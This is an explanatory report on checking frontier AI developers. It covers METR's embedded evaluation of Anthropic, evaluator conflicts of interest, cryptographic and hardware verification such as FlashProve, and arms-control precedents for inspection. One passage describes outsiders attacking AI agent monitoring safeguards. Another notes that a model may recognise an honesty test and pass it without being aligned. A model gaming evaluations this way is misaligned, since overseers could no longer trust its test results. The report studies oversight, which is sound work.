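McCandlish's explanation is plausible, since a company that has found a way to double its speed would not want to publish it. But it would sound equally plausible if the redactions hid something embarrassing. METR is the only outsider that can tell whether they do, so the report's value depends on how much readers trust METR.

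### Who pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that depends on a company for income may hesitate to criticise it. METR avoids the most direct form of this problem because, according to its website, it is funded by donations. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units by which companies charge for use of their models), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

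METR still depends on AI companies for access. It could survive financially if Anthropic denied it access, but the work its donors fund would be much harder to do.

Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is in a more awkward position. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators to test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

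Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a common pool or from government, but neither source exists yet. An evaluator paid from a pool could criticise one developer without losing its income. Brundage and colleagues also consider it urgent to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

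Accenture has a financial interest in Claude beyond its fee. Stanciuc noted that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that the two companies would form a joint business group. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, they would be criticising a product their colleagues were building a business on.

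A month after the Accenture announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic in that sense. But a firm can have a conflict of interest without being dependent, and a suspicious rival would probably give Accenture's approval less weight than METR's.

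Anthropic chose both organisations itself. A company that can choose its evaluator can avoid the strictest, and evaluators who know this have a reason to be lenient. Illinois will require annual audits, but developers will still hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping around, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

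### Who can publish, redact and end access?

METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its November assessment, while Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish. Under the terms METR described in October 2026, it may disclose that a company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the missing material. A company therefore cannot quietly remove the evidence for a conclusion. But METR cannot publish the redacted evidence, even if it thinks the redaction is unjustified.

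Anthropic can still require redactions under its newer, continuing arrangement with METR (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Since October, six METR employees have had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The redactions make repetition especially difficult, because another evaluator would need the same access to check METR's work.

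SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, for three reasons: METR is not independent of Anthropic, it has too few staff, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges thought it so odd to present METR as a real check that the proposal looked like an attempt to escape oversight.

METR has disclosed two facts that bear on its independence. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose those that remain. Readers can take the disclosed conflicts into account, but they cannot tell how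 much the conflicts affected a particular judgment.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its most critical work on Anthropic's August report. In that work, METR pointed out that the company's public statement was more reassuring than its private numbers, which an evaluator that had simply become Anthropic's friend would probably not have done. Friendship could still affect what METR chooses to investigate in ways readers would never see.

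The objection about staff is partly about money and time. Six people can learn a lot about how Anthropic monitors its agents, but they cannot watch the whole company. METR can now afford to hire, though it has to find people who understand frontier models and have no close friends at the companies that build them.

Gyges's most persuasive point is that embedded evaluators lack the legal authority of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared them. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic wants it there. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, rivals and the public would probably take it as a bad sign, which gives the company some reason to keep it. But METR might soften a report to avoid losing access, and that would be harder to see. Contracts with a long notice period and an explicit right to announce the end of access would reduce this risk, and a legal right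 of access would reduce it further.

METR's findings still have value. They are most credible when they are unwelcome to the company, because METR then has the most reason to stay quiet. Its favourable conclusions call for more caution, especially when the supporting evidence is secret.

### Have other companies followed?

OpenAI has gone further than any developer except Anthropic, and METR published the results of the three-week exercise there in October. But Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei committed Anthropic to a continuing arrangement, while they record only that Altman committed to provide the access.

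Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluation. Companies that signed a White House accord on superintelligence, including Anthropic, also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company could keep that promise by letting an evaluator test a finished model. Anthropic has said it is working with SecureBio, METR and Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

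This record fits the assurance game, in which it makes sense for companies to start with the step that exposes them least. But a sceptic could reply that the companies have agreed to the kind of oversight they can most easily control.

### What can a rival learn?

The public mainly wants to know whether a company's models are dangerous, but a rival also wants to know whether it can be careful without falling behind. The November assessment helps the rival only a little with this, because it covers how fast Anthropic is moving in much more detail than how careful it is being. If the rival learns only that Anthropic is moving faster, it could hurry too, as in the models of close races.

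Anthropic most wanted to keep the redacted evidence from rivals, but they can learn more than the public from what remains. OpenAI, for example, can compare METR's estimate with its own records to judge whether Anthropic is pulling ahead. It can also infer from Anthropic's explanation of the redactions that Anthropic has methods that would speed up other developers' research, and start looking for them.

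The tests of monitoring are more useful for building trust. A rival that reads about them learns that Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders attack their safeguards and report publicly that they had found weaknesses. A careless company would have had more to fear from this. The rival still does not learn whether the safeguards are better than its own, or whether either company will keep them next year.

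A shared evaluator could help with the comparison. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A company that has had METR in its offices knows how thoroughly METR's staff investigate and how they handle disagreement, while the public can only guess. If METR assessed several developers against the same standard, it could report that each had met it without revealing any secrets. Under Anthropic's current policy, some of the company's caution depends on "strong evidence" about its competitors' safeguards, and an evaluator that had worked inside all of them would be well placed to supply that evidence.

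METR would have to reconcile this with its promises of secrecy. METR (2026) explained in February that only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased models, or even which developer they are working with, and that they use codenames in discussions. Companies would be less willing to give METR access without such rules, but the rules also make it harder for staff to compare developers.

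An evaluator that knows several rivals' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a digital key in March and used it to run up a large bill on public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Embedded evaluators can reduce this risk by leaving the most sensitive material on the developer's machines.

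## Can a company prove compliance without revealing its secrets?

Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic had to rely on METR's judgment because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence. Cryptographers and chip engineers are developing methods that would reduce the need for such trust. A company could use them to prove a specific fact, such as that it gave evaluators the same model it sells, without handing over the model, its data or its code.

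In April 2020, Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors from companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could make claims that others can check. They recommended outside audits, but also better record-keeping in software and security features in AI chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the field of AI verification from that spring, a month before the release of GPT-3. (Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the field's success.)

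### Fixing the record in advance

A company that keeps its own records could rewrite them before an inspector arrives. To rule this out, it can make a cryptographic commitment when it creates each record. It runs the record's file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that give the same one. An inspector who later sees the file can repeat the procedure and compare the strings.

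The string does not reveal the file, but a rival could guess the file's contents. If the file contains only the word "passed" or "failed", the rival can hash both words and see which result matches the string. Companies can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

A company can also reveal one part of a record and keep the rest secret. It divides a training log into segments, hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which it publishes. If the log has a million segments, an inspector can confirm that a segment belongs to it using only that segment, the published hash, and about 20 other hashes.

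Companies could start using commitments today at almost no cost, since similar hash functions already protect ordinary internet traffic. For example, Anthropic could publish the hash of the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment, so that a court or a later auditor could check that nobody had altered it. But a company can just as easily commit to a false record, so a matching hash doesn't show that the record is true.

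### Re-running a random sample

A checker can test whether a log is true by repeating some of the work. While training a model, a company saves snapshots of it at regular intervals. The checker loads one snapshot, runs the declared code on the declared data, and sees whether the result matches the next snapshot. Scher and Thiergart suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that states could check each other's data centres partly by re-running declared work.

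If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the checker picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. This chance hardly depends on the length of the log, so in a log of a million equal segments, the checker can reach it by repeating only 0.03% of the work. The company has to commit to the log before it learns which segments the checker will pick, because otherwise it could make sure those segments are true.

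Smaller frauds are harder to catch. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 checks find one just 26% of the time, and the checker needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. A cheat could even need only one false segment, to swap the declared model for one trained in secret, and then log everything after that truthfully. The checker should therefore also re-run the segments in which the model changed most.

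Re-running a computation may not reproduce the original result exactly, even if nobody cheated, because computers round their results and the order of operations affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, it gets 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Chips do sums like these in different orders depending on how busy they are, so a checker has to accept small differences without accepting ones large enough to hide cheating.

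Researchers have made progress on this for replies from a finished model. *TOPLOC* describes a hash of the model's internal activity that tolerates rounding differences. In the paper's tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. MATS, a research training programme, lists a method called DiFR. One version needs only two tokens of output to detect almost perfectly that someone has swapped in a copy that is cheaper to run because it uses less precise numbers.

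The checker needs the model to re-run any of this, and also needs the data and code to re-run training. A company wants to hide all of these from its rivals. Scher and Thiergart would have the checker work in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order".

A perfect check of the log also does not cover computing that the company left out. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its log covers 6 million, it could have trained a forbidden model in the other 1.2 million, or on chips in a building it never declared. The checker can sample only from the list the company provides, so the 95% applies only to that list.

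### Signed reports and sealed computers

With hardware attestation, an inspector relies on a signed report from the chip instead of repeating the chip's computation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads, and the chip signs the hash with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a machine with a genuine chip loaded the approved software, without seeing the company's data.

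Attestation could also help show where a chip is. Servers around the world send it messages and time its signed replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can fake its location. The company being checked usually has the chip in its own building, so it has plenty of time to try to extract the key.

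A secure enclave goes further by sealing off part of a computer so that even its owner cannot read what is inside. An evaluator could put in secret test questions, and a company could put in its secret model. Both would approve the test program in advance, and only the score would come out. If the enclave also releases the model's hash, users can check that the company later sells the same model. This would address the worry, when companies test each other's models, that the tester might get a specially prepared version.

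Enclaves require far less extra computation than mathematical proofs, because the chip runs the ordinary calculation once, plus some encryption. But everyone has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Nvidia already sells AI chips with enclaves, though Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. Rivals would also have to study the approved program carefully, since a program that outputs too much could leak the model.

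Companies already use attestation to protect customers' data. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a 2025 Google system that gives a machine its working credentials only after checking its signed report against Google's internal reference values. It also notes that Anthropic published an attestation scheme with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025. Because Google's system checks Google's machines against Google's own values, someone else would have to supply those values to reassure a rival.

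### Proofs that hide what they prove

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. It convinces a checker that a calculation is correct without revealing anything else about the secret numbers used in it.

The mathematics also helps with a weakness of random sampling, which can easily miss a single false entry. Suppose a record consists of 1,000 numbers. Exactly one polynomial curve of degree 999 or less passes through all of them. Changing one number produces a different curve, which can meet the original in at most 999 places. If the prover has to commit to a million points along the altered curve, at least 99.9% of those points will be wrong, so a checker who looks at one random point will almost certainly find an error.

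In practice the checker does not know the true curve, so it tests whether the equations linking the model, the prompt and the reply hold at random points. Random masking keeps the values at those points from revealing the secret numbers.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best zero-knowledge methods at thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Published in November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a reply. (Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it.)

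A provider first commits to its model's weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this took about 39 minutes for the test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider can then prove individual replies after sending them. One Nvidia H100 chip can generate proofs for about 110 tokens a second. The checker never sees the weights and needs about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor for each request of 1,024 tokens.

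FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens of the model's output when it works in large batches. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only previous proof of this model's output took 14.3 hours for the same amount of text. But FlashProve still uses about 72 times as much chip time as running the model, or 94 times compared with a busy, efficient server.

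A company could reduce the computing needed by proving only a sample of its replies. It would first commit to all of them, and a checker would then pick one in every thousand for the company to prove. With each proof taking 72 times the computing of a normal reply, this would add about 7% to the company's computing. By the same arithmetic as before, if a company had used the wrong model for 1% of its replies, 300 proofs would expose it about 95% of the time.

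FlashProve is not ready for this, however. Its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, but companies normally serve models that use rounded decimals. Solberg (2026) noted in *Sable* that the two versions differed on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An honest company could therefore fail a strict check. By default, FlashProve also proves only one token, the most likely one after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but it applies a looser standard and still accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

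Solberg built Sable, a competing system that makes different compromises:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| **Models tested** | One with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token | Three with 30 to 33 billion parameters |
| **Cost compared with running the model** | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| **Longest text** | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| **What a proof covers** | One token by default | The whole reply, including random word choices and where it stops |
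| **Size of a proof** | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| **Hides the weights** | Yes | No |

The costs are not directly comparable because each system has a different baseline. The last row matters most to a company with secrets. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models that anyone can already download.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) instead left the way companies serve their models unchanged and proved randomly chosen parts of the calculation. So far this works in full only on a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and some of the secrecy guarantees remain unproved.

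Users of these systems still have to trust that the software does what the mathematics requires. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. Anthropic called the work "intermediate progress". Dmytro Syzov reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

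Anthropic says such proofs could help check limits on the pace of AI development. One proposed use, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), is to confirm that chips are serving a model rather than training a new one. A proof alone cannot confirm this, because it shows which model produced a given reply, not which chips did the work or what else they did that day. These systems also do not prove anything about how a company trained its model. If proofs of training had the same overhead as FlashProve, proving a month-long run on 10,000 chips would take 720,000 chips another month.

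Proofs of inference are better suited to another claim on Amodo's list of what companies might want to verify: that the model doing a company's internal research has passed certain tests. Outsiders know very little about how companies use their own models, and such a proof would not require a company to disclose what it was researching.

### Watching chips, power and cables

Inspectors need evidence from the hardware to find computing that is missing from the log. They can count a data centre's chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think states could do this immediately if they had access. They favour tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread a training run across many small sites.

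Inspectors then have to account for the chips' time. In the earlier example, 1.2 million chip-hours were missing from the company's log. If power meters show that the chips were idle for 500,000 of those hours, the remaining 700,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs a million. But if the declared jobs took 10% less time than the log states, another 600,000 hours are unaccounted for, and the run is possible again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists estimating how efficiently a job could run as a problem researchers still have to solve.

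Power readings can also give some indication of what chips are doing, but a cheating company could run extra work to disguise the pattern. Network taps, which copy the traffic between chips, give more detail. But they also expose sensitive data, so someone has to analyse it on a machine that both sides trust.

A simpler approach is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to it. For a model with 400 billion parameters, a full set of updates takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a thousand tokens of text take up only a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside, so that they can run models for customers but can't be used efficiently in a large training run. This requires only small changes to existing technology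 and no access to a company's code, though better methods of training over slow connections would weaken it.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a sceptical essay, argues that measures like these would hardly slow training without three additions:

- reliable proof of how much work a chip is doing and how much of its memory is in use
- frequent wiping of chips' memory, which would destroy a half-trained model
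- highly accurate re-running of the chips' outputs.

None of these is obviously feasible at short notice. According to the essay, even the full set might fail if AI systems are already inventing new algorithms quickly. That would be a serious problem for pacing, because companies are most likely to agree to a limit when AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### How long would a working system take?

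Baker and colleagues asked how states could combine such methods, as did Scher and Thiergart. Scher and Thiergart compare methods that need new technology with methods that need more access for each of three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that a test used the right model. Human inspections can often substitute for chips that have not been designed yet, if the company lets inspectors in.

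Baker and colleagues divide the work into four tasks. Checkers have to confirm that:

1. declared models and outputs came from the declared process
2. those models have the properties the rules require
3. known data centres have no unexplained computing
4. there are no hidden data centres.

They then propose six largely independent layers of checks, each of which should eventually cover all four tasks. Three use equipment (security features in chips, network taps, and sensors for things like power) and three use people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies).

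A company that cheats will choose the verification task least likely to expose it, so if three tasks each have a 95% chance of catching it and the fourth has a 20% chance, the system as a whole has only a 20% chance. Adding layers to the weak task helps. Three independent layers that each have a 50% chance of catching the company would together miss it only one time in eight. But if all three rely on the same supplier's hardware, one hidden flaw could defeat them all.

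In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research. They were most optimistic about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks the chip's activity. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around both the on-chip features and the external devices until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, by contrast, need little preparation.

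Two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, the field has reached the pilot stage. Amodo is testing network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. These pilots are useful, but a rack holds far fewer chips than the thousands that a frontier developer uses.

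Rival companies might be able to verify compliance before there is equipment that can withstand a hostile government. Many developers rent chips from cloud providers and do not control the providers' meters or bills. A provider could confirm how many chips a developer used in a month without seeing the developer's code. This would work less well for Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres.

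### What no proof can settle

Even perfect equipment would check only the rule as written. Suppose two companies agree to release a model only if it scores at least 95% on a test of honesty. An enclave could prove that the right model took the test and scored 97%, but not that the model is aligned, because the model may have recognised the test or the test may measure the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a developer can verifiably comply with a technical rule that does little to reduce the danger.

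Other claims are about how a company makes decisions rather than about computing. A company can commit to the minutes of the meeting where its safety team approved a release, and a rival can later confirm that nobody has edited them. But the minutes will not show whether the team felt free to object, whether a manager had already promised customers a date, or what happened to the last person who asked for a delay. Evaluators inside the company would have to find this out by talking to staff and watching what happens when safety and speed conflict.

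Staff can also report violations themselves. Baker and colleagues note that how well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting it within a year, a secret training run that involves 20 people has a 64% chance of being reported in that time. If only three people know that the head of safety was overruled, the chance is 14%.

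## What does arms control show about inspection between rivals?

Rival states have struggled for a century to show that they are keeping a promise without giving away their secrets, a problem that AI companies now face. They have mostly failed, and agreements to limit weapons are rare, even though arms races are expensive and both sides would often be better off without them. Inspections could ease each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse inspections because an inspector who can tell whether a base contains banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

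### The transparency–security trade-off

Inspection under an arms control agreement must reveal enough that neither side would gain by cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

Their model shows how much inspection the first requirement demands. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that inspectors notice it if it has not yet succeeded. In either case the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement, because the model assumes that finished weapons are impossible to hide. Call those benefits *S*, the gain from having the new weapons *G*, and the cost of trying to build them *k*. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, the state keeps the agreement if

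(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))·*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

In an invented example where *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, inspectors must catch at least 62.5% of cheating (*τ* ≥ 0.625). If inspectors who can catch more than half would also learn enough to make an attack tempting, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they keep arming although both would prefer to stop.

Coe and Vaynman found that if inspection carried no such danger, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Both sides could accept total inspection. Neither would be weaker than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of the arms race.

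### Iraq, battleships and a bare cupboard

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three arms races. One involved Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had a reason to keep inspectors out besides hiding weapons programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. An AI company that refuses access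 may also be protecting something other than a violation, but its rivals cannot tell from the refusal alone.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies and reporters to count. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Only inspectors could have checked such limits, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain's naval ministry, the Admiralty, warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low some of the country's stocks of war material had fallen, which its political head called the "bareness of the cupboard". Rivals can therefore have as much reason to hide weakness as strength, and an AI company that has fallen behind may resist inspection as stubbornly as the leader.

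The third case was the Cold War. Together, the three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. That share shows how important the cases are, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. These rivals had many other reasons to distrust each other. The evidence is strongest where officials recorded the fear at the time, as in the Admiralty's memo and Saddam's recordings.

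### Counting silos from space

Satellites allowed the superpowers to avoid the trade-off for some weapons. Talks on freezing their missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreements in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its weapons from them.

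The method of checking also determined what the agreements limited. Satellites could photograph silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and SALT I put no limit on warheads per missile. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. An AI agreement that limits only what outsiders can easily count, such as chips, could similarly push developers to compete on better algorithms.

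### At the factory gate

Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of which were small enough that they could be moved at night on their launchers. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have learned too much about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods.

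According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspection after 1985, when they concluded that their military opposed it mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. Inspectors might embarrass the generals but would hardly weaken the country. AI developers' boards could likewise ask whether publishing the passages that staff want to redact from safety reports would harm the company or only embarrass the staff.

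One of the negotiators' solutions was to station inspectors outside a factory to check what came out. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how this worked at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The plant still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, but inspectors could tell them apart by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

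Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant. They could watch its gates around the clock and patrol its perimeter, but could not go in. The treaty let them weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and use an imaging device to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened to look at the missile. These checks let them detect a 20-centimetre difference in size while learning little about how the SS-25 worked.

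Opening eight canisters would not have been enough alone. Suppose 80 missiles left the plant in a year and ten were disguised SS-20s. Opening eight canisters at random would have about a two-in-three chance of exposing the fraud, but only a one-in-ten chance if there were a single SS-20. The imaging device mattered because it could check every railcar, but the Federation of American Scientists recorded that it was still not working after a year. The two sides began inspections with a known gap in their checks and closed it while inspections were under way.

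Soviet inspectors did the same job outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Until their equipment arrived, they checked large cargoes with a tape measure and a fixed rod.

Other inspectors travelled from site to site. The US On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives these numbers up to June 1994, not counting the monitoring at the gates:

| Purpose | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and Russia |
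|---|---|---|
| Check each side's initial declaration | 117 | 34 |
| Watch the destruction of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Confirm that a site had stopped its banned work | 100 | 27 |
| Revisit a declared site at short notice | 105 | 105 |

By May 1991, inspectors had watched 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles being eliminated. When the inspections ended ten years later, the United States had carried out 540 and the other parties 311, according to an American ambassador's speech published by International Information Programs (2001).

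Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty could visit only places the treaty covered, so they might have missed a missile built elsewhere. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials raised the matter repeatedly from 2013 and Russia denied any violation. The treaty collapsed in 2019. Intelligence agencies had apparently found the missile without inspectors, but this did not make Russia give it up.

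### Testing the method before relying on it

Rivals may also disagree about whether a method of checking works. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep their underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratification for 16 years, largely because it doubted that Soviet explosions could be measured reliably. Distant seismometers had recorded some tests that seemed to exceed the limit.

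Differences in geology were part of the reason Soviet nuclear tests could seem larger than they were. A seismic magnitude is roughly a constant plus 0.75 times the base-10 logarithm of the explosion's yield, and the constant depends on the local rock. Shock waves travelled more efficiently from the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, than from the American site in Nevada, so the constant was higher there. If analysts used a constant that was 0.3 too low, they would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a lawful 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal 250-kiloton one.

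The Soviet Union preferred seismometers. The United States wanted to place a cable in a hole near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it. This method was expected to be more accurate, but it brought foreign technicians close to a secret weapon. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while the other's scientists measured it there. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty finally came into force.

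Amodo cites the experiment as a template for AI. Developers could easily copy its main advantage by jointly testing a method on a model that anyone can download, when neither side has a secret at stake or a violation to hide. They would learn how often the method wrongly flags an honest company, which they need to know before they attach penalties to the result.

### Chemical plants and germ laboratories

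The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent for companies because many of its inspections take place at private businesses. Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into pesticides, plastics or medicines, so inspectors have to visit ordinary factories whose owners worry about trade secrets. Industry representatives advised the negotiators, and governments held trial inspections at working plants before they agreed on the rules.

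The Chemical Weapons Convention protects sensitive information mainly through managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms instead of searching them all. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. Inspectors' instruments can compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and show only the matches, which keeps a company's recipe secret.

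Under managed access, a host that withholds something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to answer their concern in another way. AI evaluators could use a similar rule. Anthropic gave METR reasons for redacting its evidence, but under such a rule it would also have had to look for another way to satisfy readers who could not see it.

Managed access does not help with sites that inspectors never visit. Any member of the convention may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. In September 2017, the organisation that runs the inspections confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied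 responsibility.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection regime. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded its germ-weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

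The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention shows that a signed treaty gives little assurance when nobody can check compliance, but not that inspectors would have caught the violation. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. A germ laboratory can be small, and it uses much of the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory.

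Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the biological weapons treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said that the inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets, so by their account the draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Engineers have tried to reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy by controlling what an inspector's instruments reveal. A nuclear warhead is an extreme case, because its radiation can show that it is genuine, but a detailed reading would also expose secrets of its design.

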